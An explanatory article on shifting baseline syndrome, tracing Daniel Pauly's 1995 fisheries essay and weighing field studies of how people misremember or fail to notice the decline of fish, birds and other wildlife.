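# Shifting baseline syndrome and creeping normalcy: how gradual decline comes to seem normal

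## What a baseline is and how fisheries science came to worry about it

In shifting baseline syndrome, people come to accept a poorer state of nature as normal because they never knew or have forgotten what nature was like before. The fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly coined the term in 1995, in a one-page essay about his own profession. Ecologists, psychologists and historians have since adopted it. It is one of several ideas about why a long decline can look small to the people living through it. A closely related one is creeping normalcy, in which ordinary fluctuation hides a slow trend and people take each new state as normal.

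A baseline is the past or ideal state against which someone judges whether things have changed. The size of a decline depends on both the present quantity, N, and the baseline, B, and is calculated as 1 − N/B. If a bay holds 20,000 tonnes of cod today, the cod have declined by 20% from a baseline of 25,000 tonnes, but by 90% from a baseline of 200,000 tonnes.

Fisheries managers face this choice all the time. They manage fish by stock, a population of one species in one area that they assess and regulate as a unit. When a stock is depleted, they may set a recovery target, the size they want it to grow back to. In Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about “shifting baselines syndrome”* (2017), the environmental writer George Monbiot complained that the baseline for the North Sea was 1970, which let people describe stocks as almost back to their natural condition. By 1970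 mechanised fleets had been fishing there for over a hundred years. Pauly replied that the United States usually rebuilds its stocks to the levels of the 1980s, when large foreign fleets had already overfished them. Both men were speaking in an interview, not presenting a survey of fisheries policy, but their examples suggest how much the choice of baseline year can affect whether a stock counts as recovered.

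Some starting point is unavoidable. In *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept*, Alleway, Klein and colleagues (2023) point out that whoever sets a baseline also decides when the features of an ecosystem begin to matter, which can imply that whatever came earlier does not. They regard this as often necessary and not always harmful. In their account, a baseline becomes part of a syndrome when people systematically fail to set it accurately, for instance by defaulting to what they have seen themselves. Pauly, who started his own reconstruction of world fish catches at 1950, similarly told Oceana that any such choice is arbitrary. Losses can still be added up from an arbitrary date as long as it stays fixed, but if it moves forward with each new cohort of observers, earlier losses drop out of the record.

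### Pauly's essay of 1995

"Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries" appeared in the journal *Trends in Ecology and Evolution* to fill a gap. Pauly recalled in Mission Blue's *Shifting Baselines* (2012) that another contributor had failed to deliver and the ecologist Robert May had emailed him asking for a page. Pauly wrote it quickly, from memory. He described it as having "no numbers, no equations", though it has one borrowed estimate, discussed below.

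Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists takes as its baseline the stock sizes and mix of species it found when it started work, and measures later changes against that. By the time the next generation starts, the stocks have shrunk further, and the newcomers adopt the smaller stocks as their baseline. He concluded that scientists who work this way will underestimate the losses from overfishing and set recovery targets too low.

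He blamed this partly on how his discipline treats old information. Astronomers have a framework for using ancient observations, including Sumerian and Chinese records that are thousands of years old. Oceanographers can combine scattered early readings of sea temperature into long series. Pauly thought that fisheries scientists had nothing comparable and so dismissed earlier accounts of large or plentiful fish as anecdotes.

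Pauly's example came from a colleague's grandfather, who fished for mackerel in the 1920s in the Kattegat, the sea between Denmark and Sweden. Bluefin tuna kept getting tangled in his nets, which annoyed him because nobody would buy the tuna. Pauly considered this account as factual as a temperature reading. One fisherman's memory can't establish how many tuna there were, but it is decent evidence that they were often present in waters where a scientist starting out in the 1990s would not have expected such a large predator.

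The borrowed estimate was that the biomass (total living weight) of fish and other exploited animals off Canada's Atlantic coast had fallen to less than 10% of its level two centuries earlier. It came from MacIntyre, Estep and Noji (1995), in *Is it deforestation or desertification when we do it to the ocean?*, who collected anecdotal evidence on 60 marine species and put the biomass of several North Atlantic fishing regions at 3–10% of its former level. The range is wide, and it reflects any exaggerations or omissions in the original accounts. Still, scientists could not have made a two-century comparison using only baselines from their own careers.

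Ecological change is easier to lose track of in the sea than in a forest, where felled trees leave stumps. According to *The potential of historical ecology to aid understanding of human–ocean interactions* (2022), people could not directly observe ecological change below the surface until recent decades, so the history of marine ecosystems is largely unknown.

Pauly offered an observation about scientists. He did not ask older and younger colleagues what they regarded as a healthy stock, and he made no claim about how the public sees the sea. Scientists may simply start their comparisons where their data start. Soga and Gaston (2018), in *Shifting baseline syndrome*, cite an analysis of European biodiversity monitoring which found that most schemes began late in the twentieth century, after human pressure had already reached more than half its present magnitude. But relying on late data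 leads to a different mistake from the one Pauly described, in which the baseline moves as younger scientists replace older ones. If everyone uses a survey that began in 1970, scientists of all ages share a baseline that stays at 1970.

His description also fits some fisheries work better than others. Many modern stock assessments include historical catches, or estimate how much fishing had reduced a stock before good data began. Managers have sometimes used older evidence that researchers found. Alleway and colleagues describe the snapper fishery of eastern Australia, where researchers reconstructed catches and fishing effort for up to 60 years before the existing baseline, and assessors then started their model at an earlier date.

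### How much three careers can hide

Suppose a stock of 100,000 tonnes shrinks by 2% a year, and a scientific career lasts 30 years. After t years the stock is 100,000 × 0.98^t tonnes. Three scientists study it, each starting on the day the previous one retires.

| Career | Stock at start (tonnes) | Stock at end (tonnes) | Loss against that career's baseline | Loss against the original stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
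| Years 0–30 | 100,000 | 54,500 | 45% | 45% |
| Years 30–60 | 54,500 | 29,800 | 45% | 70% |
| Years 60–90 | 29,800 | 16,200 | 45% | 84% |

A fish stock that shrinks by 2% a year loses about 45% of its weight over a scientist's 30-year career (0.98^30 ≈ 0.545). Three scientists who study it one after another would each describe a serious but not catastrophic decline. Over their three careers, however, the stock loses about 84% of its original weight (0.545^3 ≈ 0.16).

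The first scientist sees 45,500 tonnes of fish disappear, the second 24,800 and the third 13,500. Someone comparing these losses might conclude that the problem was easing, even though the percentage rate of decline had not changed in 90 years. If the third scientist sets a recovery target equal to the stock at the start of their career, managers could meet it and announce a full recovery with only 30% of the original fish.

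A loss of 45% is large, and all three scientists in this example notice it and remember it correctly. The baseline shifts at the two handovers, when a newcomer does not learn, or does not use, the predecessor's starting figure. Real careers overlap, and scientists leave papers behind, so the size of the effect in practice depends on how often that transfer fails, which cannot be determined from the arithmetic. Where the earlier figures survive, the remedy is simple. Pauly later wrote in The Solutions Journal that people can appreciate the whole loss only by combining the declines that successive generations noted, which in the example means multiplying three numbers.

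### Anecdotes as data

Pauly wanted scientists to treat anecdotes as data because, for most species, the earlier figures have been lost or never existed. But a traveller's remark about "extraordinarily numerous" fish could mean almost anything, and researchers may read into it what they hope to find.

Pauly and three co-authors later tested part of this worry in *Gaining Perspective on What We've Lost* (Al-Abdulrazzak, Naidoo and colleagues, 2012). They took 50 accounts of marine animals, written between 1330 and 1940, from texts on the Persian Gulf, the Falkland Islands and Raja Ampat in Indonesia. They removed names, dates and passages in noticeably old-fashioned language so that readers would not assume that older meant more plentiful. Then they paid 50 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to rate each species on a five-step scale from "abundant" to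 "absent". They discarded ten surveys, four because the person failed a trick question and six because the person finished in under ten minutes.

The remaining 40 people agreed fairly well, scoring 0.74 and 0.83 on two measures where 1 is perfect agreement. They scored only 0.41 on a third, Fleiss' kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Al-Abdulrazzak and colleagues attribute the low score to 73% of all answers falling into two categories, "common" and "abundant". That is plausible, but it also means the readers seldom had to make the harder distinctions.

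Untrained readers, then, can interpret old texts in roughly the same way, but their agreement doesn't show that the texts are true. The scale is also biased. It defines "abundant" as an account with no evidence of human use or of reduced numbers, so a writer who simply failed to mention fishing pushes the rating up. The researchers accept that coding allows only broad inferences about past abundance. Their best example of why it is still useful is the sawfish of the Persian Gulf. Eyewitness accounts by eighteenth-century pearl divers suggest that sawfish were once abundant there. Accounts today are extremely rare, and the lack of quantitative data has stalled plans to manage the species, so even a rough baseline is worth having.

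### Earlier versions of the idea

Pauly told Mission Blue that the idea was "in the air" in 1995, and several people had come near it. The oldest case that Alleway and colleagues mention dates from 1903, when H. C. Dannevig, a fisheries superintendent in Australia, reported whether fishers thought the supply of Murray cod was holding steady or falling. Opinion changed very evenly from the younger men to the older. Researchers would now look for this pattern as a sign of shifting baselines, but Dannevig took it to show how the supply of cod was "drifting". He was using the fishers' memories to learn about the fish, much as Pauly would later recommend, rather than studying the memories themselves.

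Some histories of the concept begin instead with the landscape architect Ian McHarg, who in *Design With Nature* (1969) compared the modern landscape with the one ancient people lived on. This comparison uses a very distant baseline, but it doesn't explain why people's baselines move.

The American naturalist Robert Michael Pyle came closer with what he called the extinction of experience, an idea he dates to writings of 1978 and 1993. *Nature matrix* (Pyle, 2003) restates the idea that when common plants and animals vanish from the area a person can easily reach, that person becomes increasingly used to their absence. People who recognise fewer species care less about them and do less to protect them, which leads to further losses. This cycle can happen within a single lifetime and, unlike in Pauly's essay, the lowered expectation helps cause the next decline. Pyle tried to measure the loss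 of contact by the rate at which butterflies disappeared from four American cities, but he left the link to people's attitudes for others to test.

The psychologists Kahn and Friedman interviewed 72 first-, third- and fifth-grade children in Houston, Texas, a city with oil refineries and badly polluted waterways (*Environmental Views and Values of Children in an Inner-City Black Community*, 1995). Kahn recalls in *Environmental Amnesia* (2015) that about two-thirds said they knew about air and water pollution, and many could explain them well, but only one-third thought Houston had any. His explanation is that people recognise pollution by comparison with somewhere cleaner, and these children had hardly been anywhere cleaner.

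The result is striking, but it is weak evidence for a claim about generations. The interviews covered only children, so they cannot show that Houston's parents or grandparents had a higher standard. A child may also have learned the word "pollution" at school without anyone mentioning the local refineries. In 1995 Kahn and Friedman discussed their findings mainly in terms of moral development. Kahn (2002) made the full argument about generations in *Children's Affiliations with Nature*, where he called the problem "environmental generational amnesia". He argued that each generation grows up accepting a more damaged environment as normal because it never experienced a healthier one.

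### From scientists to everyone

Pauly also extended his claim from the careers of experts to everyone's lives. In The Solutions Journal he wrote that every generation begins its conscious life by assessing the world around it and uses what it sees as the baseline for later change. He added that some forgetting is welcome, since young people now struggle to understand how anyone put up with smoking in enclosed public places. Monbiot has taken the idea further, telling Oceana that he uses it to explain why people accept tyranny and the erosion of democracy. He offered that as an analogy, and evidence from fisheries can't show whether it holds.

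Later summaries have tended to attribute the broad version to the essay. Soga and Gaston credit Pauly in 1995 with an observation about "fishers and marine scientists", although later work added the fishers. The difference matters for the evidence because fisheries scientists are few, and they have archives, training and a professional duty to look things up. If they lose track of the past, ordinary people might well do worse, but a fisher who has worked the same reef for fifty years might do better. To find out, researchers have to ask them, and by 2024 they had done so often enough for Soga and Gaston (2024) to review 73 case studies in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*.

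The definition of shifting baseline syndrome now in general use comes from Soga and Gaston's 2018 review. They define it as a gradual change in people's standards for the condition nature should be in, which happens because people have not experienced, do not remember or do not know its past condition. This covers both the newcomer who never saw the tuna (generational amnesia) and the old fisherman who saw them but no longer remembers (personal amnesia). An archive might correct the newcomer's view, but the fisherman may see no reason to consult one.

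## Four ways people get the past wrong

People can misjudge how nature has changed in two ways as well as through generational and personal amnesia. A fisherman may not notice that tuna are declining if it happens slowly, and someone else may sincerely describe an abundance that never existed.

Papworth, Rist and colleagues (2009), in *Evidence for shifting baseline syndrome in conservation*, count only the two kinds of amnesia as shifting baseline syndrome and treat change blindness and memory illusions as separate mistakes. Change blindness is a failure to notice a change that took place in front of the observer. A memory illusion is a false memory, such as one of a decline that did not happen.

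To tell the four apart, a researcher asks whether the environment really changed, and whether people's perceptions of it differ by age or experience.

| Failure | Did the environment change? | Do perceptions differ by age or experience? | What has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generational amnesia | Yes | Yes | Newcomers never learned of the earlier state |
| Personal amnesia | Yes | Not necessarily | People have replaced their memory of the earlier state with the present one |
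| Change blindness | Yes | Not necessarily | Observers did not notice the change |
| Memory illusion | No, or not in the way people remember | Either | People remember something that did not happen |

These two questions don't distinguish personal amnesia from change blindness, because in both cases the environment changed and people of any age may deny it. A researcher would also need to know whether the person ever noticed the earlier state, perhaps from a diary or interview from the time, and such evidence is rare.

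The distinctions matter because the remedies differ. E. J. Milner-Gulland, who co-wrote the paper, told the environmental news site Mongabay that where a community has generational amnesia, conservationists could enlist older residents to tell younger ones how things used to be. If people have personal amnesia, talking with them about old photographs or specimens might be enough to bring the memories back. But if the older residents have a memory illusion, asking them to teach the young would spread the mistake.

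### Why stories of bigger catches are not enough

According to Papworth and colleagues, researchers can demonstrate the syndrome only if they document a real change in the environment and compare people's perceptions with that record. Stories of bigger catches in the past, like those that older fishers in Mexico's Gulf of California told Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005), are not enough by themselves.

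Older fishers can truthfully report bigger best catches than younger ones even if the stock has not declined, because they have fished for longer. Suppose that the stock never changes and that a fisher has a 5% chance each year of landing an exceptionally large fish. After five years at sea, 23% of fishers will have landed one (1 − 0.95^5). After 40 years, 87% will have (1 − 0.95^40).

Older fishers may also have used different gear or fished in different places, and people tend to remember their best days better than their ordinary ones. An independent record of the stock can't remove all these problems, but it can show whether there was a decline that younger fishers could be unaware of. Without one, even agreement between older and younger fishers is hard to interpret, since it could mean that everyone knows about a decline or that everyone has forgotten it.

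### Birds in a Yorkshire village

Papworth and colleagues present three case studies, two on bushmeat (the meat of wild animals) in Gabon and Equatorial Guinea and one on birds in the Yorkshire village of Cherry Burton, England. In Imperial College London's *Village bird study highlights loss of wildlife knowledge* (2009), Milner-Gulland remarks that local people's recollections are particularly useful in places without earlier scientific monitoring. Researchers are least able to check recollections in those same places, but in Yorkshire they had bird records for comparison.

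The researchers asked 50 residents to name the three most common birds in the village for each of two dates, 2006 and 20 years earlier. They scored each list by how close it came to the correct one. The correct answers were wood pigeon, feral pigeon and starling for the earlier date, and wood pigeon, blackbird and starling for 2006. They also asked whether four familiar birds had become more or less common. House sparrows and starlings had declined, while wood pigeons and blue tits had increased.

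Older residents named the earlier birds more accurately than younger ones did, as generational amnesia predicts. The two groups did equally well on the birds of 2006, so the older residents' advantage probably came from knowing more about the past rather than from being better birdwatchers.

The questions about trends gave a similar result for three of the four species, all but the blue tit. Imperial's press release says that accuracy rose with age, whereas the paper relates it to how long people had lived in the village. The two usually go together. But if years of residence are what count, a 60-year-old who moved in last spring would know no more about past trends than a teenager, and the village could lose its knowledge when long-term residents move away as well as when they die.

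The evidence for personal amnesia comes from the 18 villagers (36%) who named the same three birds for both dates. Their lists tended to match the birds of 2006 better than those of 20 years earlier. Milner-Gulland told Mongabay that this suggests they had been updating their idea of the past without realising it. The researchers found nothing that set these people apart from the other villagers.

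This second finding is weaker than the first, because a villager who had never paid attention to birds might reasonably give today's list as a best guess for the past. Someone would have had to interview these 18 people in the 1980s to show that they had forgotten what they once knew.

The change was also small. Two of the three most common birds were the same at both dates, so a resident who gave a perfect list for 2006 and repeated it for the earlier date would have got two out of three right. The starling stayed in the top three even though its numbers fell, so the question about the most common birds could not detect that decline. The third bird changed from the feral pigeon to the blackbird, which few people would call a deterioration of nature.

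Fifty people in one village is also a small sample, and the youngest adults among them would have been children at the earlier date, so it's no surprise if they could not rank the local birds of that time. The lead author, Sarah Papworth, said in the press release that if the trend continued, the knowledge would disappear within a couple more generations. She may be right, but a single survey cannot show a trend in what people know.

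Most importantly, the researchers tested what villagers knew, while shifting baseline syndrome is about what people accept. A resident might not know that sparrows were once more common and still think the village should have more of them. Imperial College London presented the results as worrying, arguing that people who don't know things were better will more readily accept a degraded environment. That is a reasonable guess, but the villagers' lists of birds can't confirm it.

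### Houston's children

Kahn and Friedman's interviews with Houston schoolchildren, often cited as early evidence of generational amnesia, meet neither condition. Only a third of the children believed their city was polluted, and the researchers had good reason to think the others were wrong. But the researchers did not document how the city's pollution had changed, or compare the children with people who had known a cleaner Houston.

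Comparing the children with their parents would not have been enough to show generational amnesia either, because adults know more than children about most things. In separate interviews, 24 Black parents in Houston were well aware of pollution. According to *Environmental Views and Values of Children in an Inner-City Black Community*, both developmental and cultural factors limited the children's awareness of environmental problems. Generational amnesia requires the ignorance to last into adulthood, but a first-grader who has not noticed the refineries may well notice them by the age of 20.

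Most of the children also believed that polluting a waterway broke a moral obligation, so their standard for how people should treat water was fairly high. But many of them did not recognize that their own city fell short of it. That problem is probably easier to correct than low standards.

Later retellings have oversimplified the result. The University of Washington's *What counts as nature* (2017) reports that most of the children could explain air pollution and point to other polluted cities but not to their own. In Tricoles's *How Environmental Generational Amnesia Affects Our Mental Health* (2023), an interview with Kahn, the children answer that Houston has no pollution, with no mention of the third of them who thought it did.

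Kahn still thinks the interviews revealed something real. On the University of Washington's *Environmental Generational Amnesia* page, he describes the research as modest in quantity but consistent across cultures and environments. He also argues that his idea is more pessimistic than Pauly's. Scientists who have lost track of old data can look it up, but children build their understanding of nature from the nature around them, and Kahn expects that understanding to resist later correction. The Houston interviews are not enough to show whether it does. One test would be to take some of the children to a much cleaner city, bring them home and repeat the question.

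### Missing a change as it happens

Psychologists have studied change blindness mostly with sudden changes, which normally produce a flicker that draws the eye. If the experimenter hides the flicker, for example by briefly blanking the screen, viewers often miss large changes to a picture. A slow change produces no flicker, so viewers can miss it even when the experimenter hides nothing.

In *A novel, semi-automatic procedure for generating slow change blindness stimuli*, Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024) showed 923 people a 20-second cartoon video in which a large central object, such as a car, faded from one colour to another over 16 seconds. Each video also had one to three quick, one-second changes. The researchers told viewers that the image might change and asked them to look for changes. Only 12% of viewers reported the slow colour change, while the detection rate for the quick changes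 was 44%.

To check whether the colours were just too similar, the researchers took three videos in which nobody had noticed yellow turning to orange, and made the same change happen quickly. Nearly 80% of a new group noticed it. The researchers also removed the quick changes that might have distracted people from the slow one, and showed three videos each to 58 people, who caught the slow change in only 4 of 174 viewings. The slowness of the change seems to be the main reason people missed it, although viewers may still have assumed that they should look for something abrupt.

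In a second set of experiments, reported in *Memory representations during slow change blindness*, Frey, Koenig and colleagues (2024) asked what such viewers remember. As soon as the video ended, the researchers covered the picture. Some viewers saw a plain grey cover, which leaves the brief after-trace of an image undisturbed. Others saw a busy cartoon, which wipes out that trace. The viewers then saw the object again in its first colour, its last colour or a completely different one, and said whether it matched what they had seen just before the cover appeared.

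After the grey cover, people accepted the last colour more often than the first. After the cartoon, they accepted both about equally, but were much less likely to accept the unrelated colour. The researchers concluded that viewers had two kinds of memory of the object: a precise one that lasted only moments and mainly held the recent colour, and a longer-lasting one that was too vague to distinguish yellow from orange. Comparing the two memories would not necessarily have revealed the change. In one of these experiments, 96.6% of 417 viewers failed to report the change even though the researchers had just asked them about that object.

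The researchers predict that if vague memory were the whole explanation, viewers would notice a slow change between two very different colours. But in their first study, about three-quarters of viewers missed even the easiest combination, blue turning to yellow. It seems that many people remembered the colours well enough to detect the change but did not make the comparison.

Frey and colleagues also describe an older experiment in which viewers failed to notice a scene gradually rotating but did notice when it jumped back to the original view. By then, their mental picture of the scene had changed with the rotation, so the original view looked new.

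These percentages come from changes lasting 16 seconds and shouldn't be applied to changes over 20 years. Villagers have photographs, neighbours and plenty of time to think about sparrows, but they are not usually watching for changes. The experiments do show that people can miss a large change because it is slow, even when they are looking straight at it and trying to spot changes. They also suggest that change blindness and personal amnesia are closely related, since viewers miss changes partly because they remember poorly how things looked before.

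### Remembering a decline that did not happen

People can also make the opposite mistake and see a decline where there was none. The most thorough evidence comes from *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023), which collected 177 survey questions about whether other people's morality had changed. Pollsters had asked these questions of a total of 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019. On 84% of the questions, most respondents said morality had got worse, and the proportion who said so was about the same in every decade. Surveys in 59 other countries gave similar results.

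Mastroianni and Gilbert then looked for evidence of the decline itself. They found 107 survey questions, put to over four million Americans between 1965 and 2020, about people's behaviour at the time, with no comparison to the past. If morality had been falling for decades, the answers should have got worse. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3% of the variation in the answers.

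Mastroianni and Gilbert raise an obvious objection to their own argument. Residents of Los Angeles might have called the traffic "heavy" in both 1942 and 2022, but that would not show that traffic had stayed the same. Likewise, if people's standards for decent behaviour had slipped along with the behaviour, their ratings would look stable throughout a real decline. A shifting baseline could therefore produce the data that Mastroianni and Gilbert use to argue that behaviour has not changed.

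They reply that most of their questions concerned specific acts, such as whether the respondent had been mugged in the past year or had let a stranger go ahead in a queue. The meaning of "mugged" is unlikely to have changed enough to hide a decline. The reply is weaker for other questions, such as whether people had treated the respondent with respect all day, because what counts as respect can easily change. People may also exaggerate their own good deeds. But there is some support from outside the surveys. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a laboratory game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate, players cooperated more in 2017 than in 1956. The case against a general decline in everyday decency is therefore good, though not conclusive.

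Mastroianni and Gilbert propose that two biases combine to make people believe in moral decline. People hear more bad news than good about strangers, so the present looks bad. Bad memories also fade faster than good ones, or become less painful, so the past looks better than it was. If this is right, the belief should weaken when people think about those they know personally, about whom they have mostly positive information. A study of 283 Americans found this pattern. Participants thought that people in general had become less kind and honest since 2005, but that the individuals they had known throughout that time had improved. People could think well of their friends for many other reasons, and Mastroianni and Gilbert accept that they have not shown that the two biases cause the illusion.

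The belief should also weaken for periods that people cannot remember. In a test of this, 387 Americans rated how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were at several dates, on a seven-point scale. The average rating was 4.27 for 2021, 4.96 for the year the participant turned 20 and 5.13 for the year the participant was born. It was 5.14 for 20 years before the participant's birth and 5.05 for 40 years before. Whatever their age, participants thought the decline had started around the time they were born.

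Older participants reported a larger total decline than younger ones because they were describing more years, but the rate per year was the same. If morality had really been falling for a century, these answers would look like a clear case of generational amnesia, with each cohort seeing only the decline in its own lifetime and taking the level at its birth as normal. The only reason to call the reported decline an illusion instead is the separate evidence about how people behaved.

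## Field studies of whether younger people expect less of nature

By 2005 many researchers accepted Pauly's idea, but they had done little to test it quantitatively. Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues tested it that year by interviewing 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had declined steeply over 60 years. They asked the fishers which species and fishing sites had become depleted. Old fishers named five times as many species and four times as many sites as young fishers did.

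They also compared fishers' best-ever catches of Gulf grouper, a large reef fish. On their best day, old fishers had landed up to 25 times as many as young ones. This is better evidence about fish numbers than about expectations, because a young fisher who has never had such a day may still know that his grandfather did. Stronger evidence about expectations is that few young fishers realised large species had ever been common, or that sites near the shore had been productive, while older people in the same communities still remembered both.

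The three generations did not differ significantly in how fast they had seen species and sites disappear. The old fishers seem to have listed more losses mainly because they had been fishing for longer. Pauly's account predicts this pattern if people count only the losses of their own careers. But the same pattern would appear if fishers thought the question was about their own experience and left out what they had heard from others. Generational amnesia also requires that the fish really disappeared.

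Separate evidence indicates that large fish did become scarcer. According to Scripps' *Study Reveals Impacts of Fisheries on Gulf of California Coastal Marine Ecosystems*, sharks and several kinds of large grouper were among the most important catches of the 1970s but had become rare by 2000. Fishing increased dramatically over that period, mostly with gillnets. Another set of interviews, in *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California*, compared fishers' views of the change since 1970, so that everyone was describing the same period. Older fishers still tended to report a larger decline than younger ones.

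### Three kinds of fishing in one Brazilian town

For *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries*, Bender, Machado and colleagues (2014) interviewed 214 fishers in Arraial do Cabo, a town of about 20,000 people in the state of Rio de Janeiro. Some fished with hook and line, some with spears and some with beach seines, large nets that crews set around a passing school. The researchers compared the fishers' accounts with 16 years of landing records for bluefish and with counts divers made between 1992 and 2012.

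The sources all indicated that fish had declined. Line fishers considered about 1,200 kg of bluefish a good day's catch in the 1960s, but about 370 kg a great one at the time of the study. In the landing records, catch per hour trended downward from 1992 to 2008. The divers found fewer groupers over time, and after 1995 they recorded no greenback parrotfish, a large species that lives only in Brazil.

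Bender and colleagues then asked each fisher to name the species that were overexploited. The table gives the average number for each group.

| Type of fishing | Beginners | Intermediate | Experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hook and line | 2.0 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| Beach seine | 2.3 | 6.0 | 9.0 |
| Spear | 1.4 | 5.8 | 8.9 |

Experienced fishers named about four to six times as many species as beginners. People had taken up spearfishing more recently, so the researchers counted spearfishers as experienced after more than 15 years' practice, compared with more than 30 for line and seine fishers. If beginners name few species only because the fish had already declined when they started, these shorter careers should have made the gap among spearfishers smaller than it was, unless their target species declined much faster. Some of the difference probably comes from ordinary learning, since a person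 in their second year of fishing knows fewer species of any kind, overexploited or not.

Most of the fishers (177 of 214, or 83%) also said that the fish they exploited had become less abundant. Since only 37 did not say this, at least 33 of the 70 beginners must have recognised the decline. Many beginners seem to have known about it in general without knowing how many species and sites it had affected.

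Bender and colleagues also asked how many of the species people now pursue had once been discarded, a question closer to what fishers regard as a normal catch. Experienced spearfishers named 7.4 on average, and beginners named 1.8. Only beginners listed surgeonfish among their targets. Someone who starts out spearing surgeonfish may not know that earlier divers did not bother with them, as the fisherman in Pauly's anecdote did not bother with tuna.

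### Forgetting the animals of the Yangtze

Researchers studied whether people along the Yangtze in China remembered animals that had vanished altogether. A survey in 2006 looked for the baiji, or Yangtze river dolphin, and found none (Mongabay, *Even megafauna can be quickly forgotten*, 2010). Samuel Turvey, a zoologist on that expedition, returned in 2008 to interview people in fishing communities. *Fisherman interviews along the Yangtze* (Turvey, 2009) explains that the team wanted to learn whether the baiji had really gone and why it had declined. The team worked with an institute in Wuhan that had kept a captive baiji, Qi Qi, for more than 22 years.

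Older fishers' memories helped the researchers date the disappearances. Turvey, Risley and colleagues (2012), in *River Dolphins Can Act as Population Trend Indicators in Degraded Freshwater Systems*, used more than 300 records of last sightings from the interviews to compare the baiji with two fish, the Yangtze paddlefish and Reeves' shad. Both fish had been economically important and have probably died out in the river.

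In *Rapidly Shifting Baselines in Yangtze Fishing Communities* (2010), Turvey, Barrett and colleagues found through interviews that younger fishers were much less likely than older ones to have heard of the baiji or the paddlefish. More than 70% of those under 40 did not know that the paddlefish existed, although it was one of the largest freshwater fish in the world. Yet people of all ages knew that the river was in decline.

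Asking people whether they have heard of an animal avoids some of the trouble with asking them to list depleted species, because they can hear of a giant fish without decades of fishing experience. Someone does have to mention it to them, and older people on the Yangtze seem to have seldom done so. The result is among the clearest signs that knowledge can fail to pass between generations even when the people who have it are still alive and live in the same communities. As with the Yorkshire villagers, it is less clear how losing this knowledge affected people's standards.

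### Smaller trophies at the same price

The best-known pictures of a shifting baseline come from Key West, Florida, where large charter boats take tourists fishing on the coral reefs. After each trip the crew hangs the biggest fish on a board, and passengers pose beside them. McClenachan (2009), in *Documenting Loss of Large Trophy Fish from the Florida Keys*, measured 1,275 fish in these photographs. One professional photographer took the older ones between 1956 and 1985, and McClenachan took a new set in 2007. The boards had stayed the same size, so she could use them for scale.

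The average trophy fish weighed 19.9 kg in the late 1950s and 2.3 kg in 2007, a fall of 88%. Average length fell from 92 cm to 42 cm. Small species had replaced large ones on the boards, while the fish within each group, apart from sharks, had mostly not shrunk. In 1956–1960, big groupers made up a quarter of the displayed fish and two-thirds of their weight. By 2007, 72% of the trophies were snappers, averaging between 33 and 38 cm.

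Fishing rules explain some of this change. Regulators banned landing two large grouper species in the 1990s, so passengers in 2007 could not have displayed them. But the decline remained significant when McClenachan left out all the species that anglers may no longer land. Most of the modern photographs were taken in January, but there was no sign in the older records that January fish were unusually small.

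Adjusted for inflation, a day's fishing cost between $40 and $48 throughout the period. The number of passengers per trip also did not change significantly between 1982 and 2006. McClenachan calls this a shifted baseline among recreational fishers, who kept paying about the same for a much poorer catch.

The photographs are excellent evidence that the fish got smaller, but McClenachan did not ask any passengers what they knew or expected. Tourists on a day trip may mainly want to be out on the water with their families. Some may have known about the giant groupers and settled for snapper. Many of the 2007 passengers had presumably never visited Key West before, so they had no local baseline to shift. To show that expectations had fallen, someone would have had to ask passengers in both periods what they hoped to catch.

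Fishing had already changed the reef by the time the 1950s pictures were taken. Commercial crews had been catching large groupers there since at least the 1880s, and a shark fishery had reduced the shark population in the 1930s and 1940s. Anyone who treats the oldest photograph as the reef's natural state therefore still underestimates the decline, though by less than someone without the photographs.

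### British birds and the people who manage them

In Britain, Jones, Turvey and colleagues (2020) compared people's beliefs about birds with long-running bird counts in *Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation*. They used online questionnaires to ask 330 people how ten species had changed over the long term. Older participants' answers agreed significantly better with the counts than younger participants' did. The Yorkshire village study had found the same with fewer people and fewer species.

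The survey also addressed whether people who know less about past abundance want less done about the decline, which the village study had left open. For three declining species, older people were more likely than younger people to see a greater need for conservation. Jones and colleagues present this as the first empirical investigation of how the syndrome affects the public's view of what needs conserving.

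That makes it an important result, but the link between knowledge and support rests only on their correlation with age. Older people might care more about birds because they have gardens or more time to watch them, and so might want more conservation even if they knew nothing about the past. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to give some younger people the historical figures and see whether their answers changed. The difference also concerned only three species, so it does not show that younger people are less willing to protect birds in general.

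Three of the same researchers got a different result in 2021, when they interviewed 44 professionals and volunteers who manage, monitor or set targets for birds in England. They asked about the present and maximum abundance of each of six species, and the abundance that managers should aim for. Most studies of the syndrome don't include a direct question about standards like the last one. Less experienced people did not answer any of the three questions significantly differently from more experienced people.

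With only 44 interviews, the researchers could easily have missed a modest effect, so they calculated what a larger sample might have found. They concluded that any effect would be too small to matter much in practice. They also asked interviewees how high a priority each species should be for conservation. The influence of experience on their answers varied by species, and for one bird the answers suggested a lifting baseline, in which people come to expect more than their predecessors did.

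Pauly's essay was about professionals, so this study is one of the closest tests of his original claim, and its results contradicted it. This is probably because England's bird managers have what he thought fisheries scientists lacked, a long series of counts that everyone in the field knows and uses. The result may not apply to managers of fish, insects or anything else that people have counted less carefully. But it suggests that the baseline need not move when one generation of experts replaces another, as long as the earlier figures are easy to find.

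### Age and experience in a Chinese new town

Older people have usually had more experience of a place, which makes the effects of age and experience hard to separate. Qunli New Town, a recently built district of Harbin in northeastern China, is a good place to study them separately because a 60-year-old resident may have known the area for only a few years. Developers built the town over farmland, fishponds and marsh, and an urban population replaced most of the rural one.

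The environment there also got worse and then better. Official records show 79 species of fish in the local stretch of the Songhua River in the 1970s, 56 in 1990, 34 in 2000 and 64 in 2020, after the authorities cleaned up the water and restocked the river. New wetland parks have attracted threatened birds such as the Oriental stork.

Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, interviewed 42 local people and then analysed an online survey of 1,018. Of the survey's 14 questions about the local environment, five were about conditions before the land was developed and nine were about conditions afterwards. The researchers checked the answers against official records.

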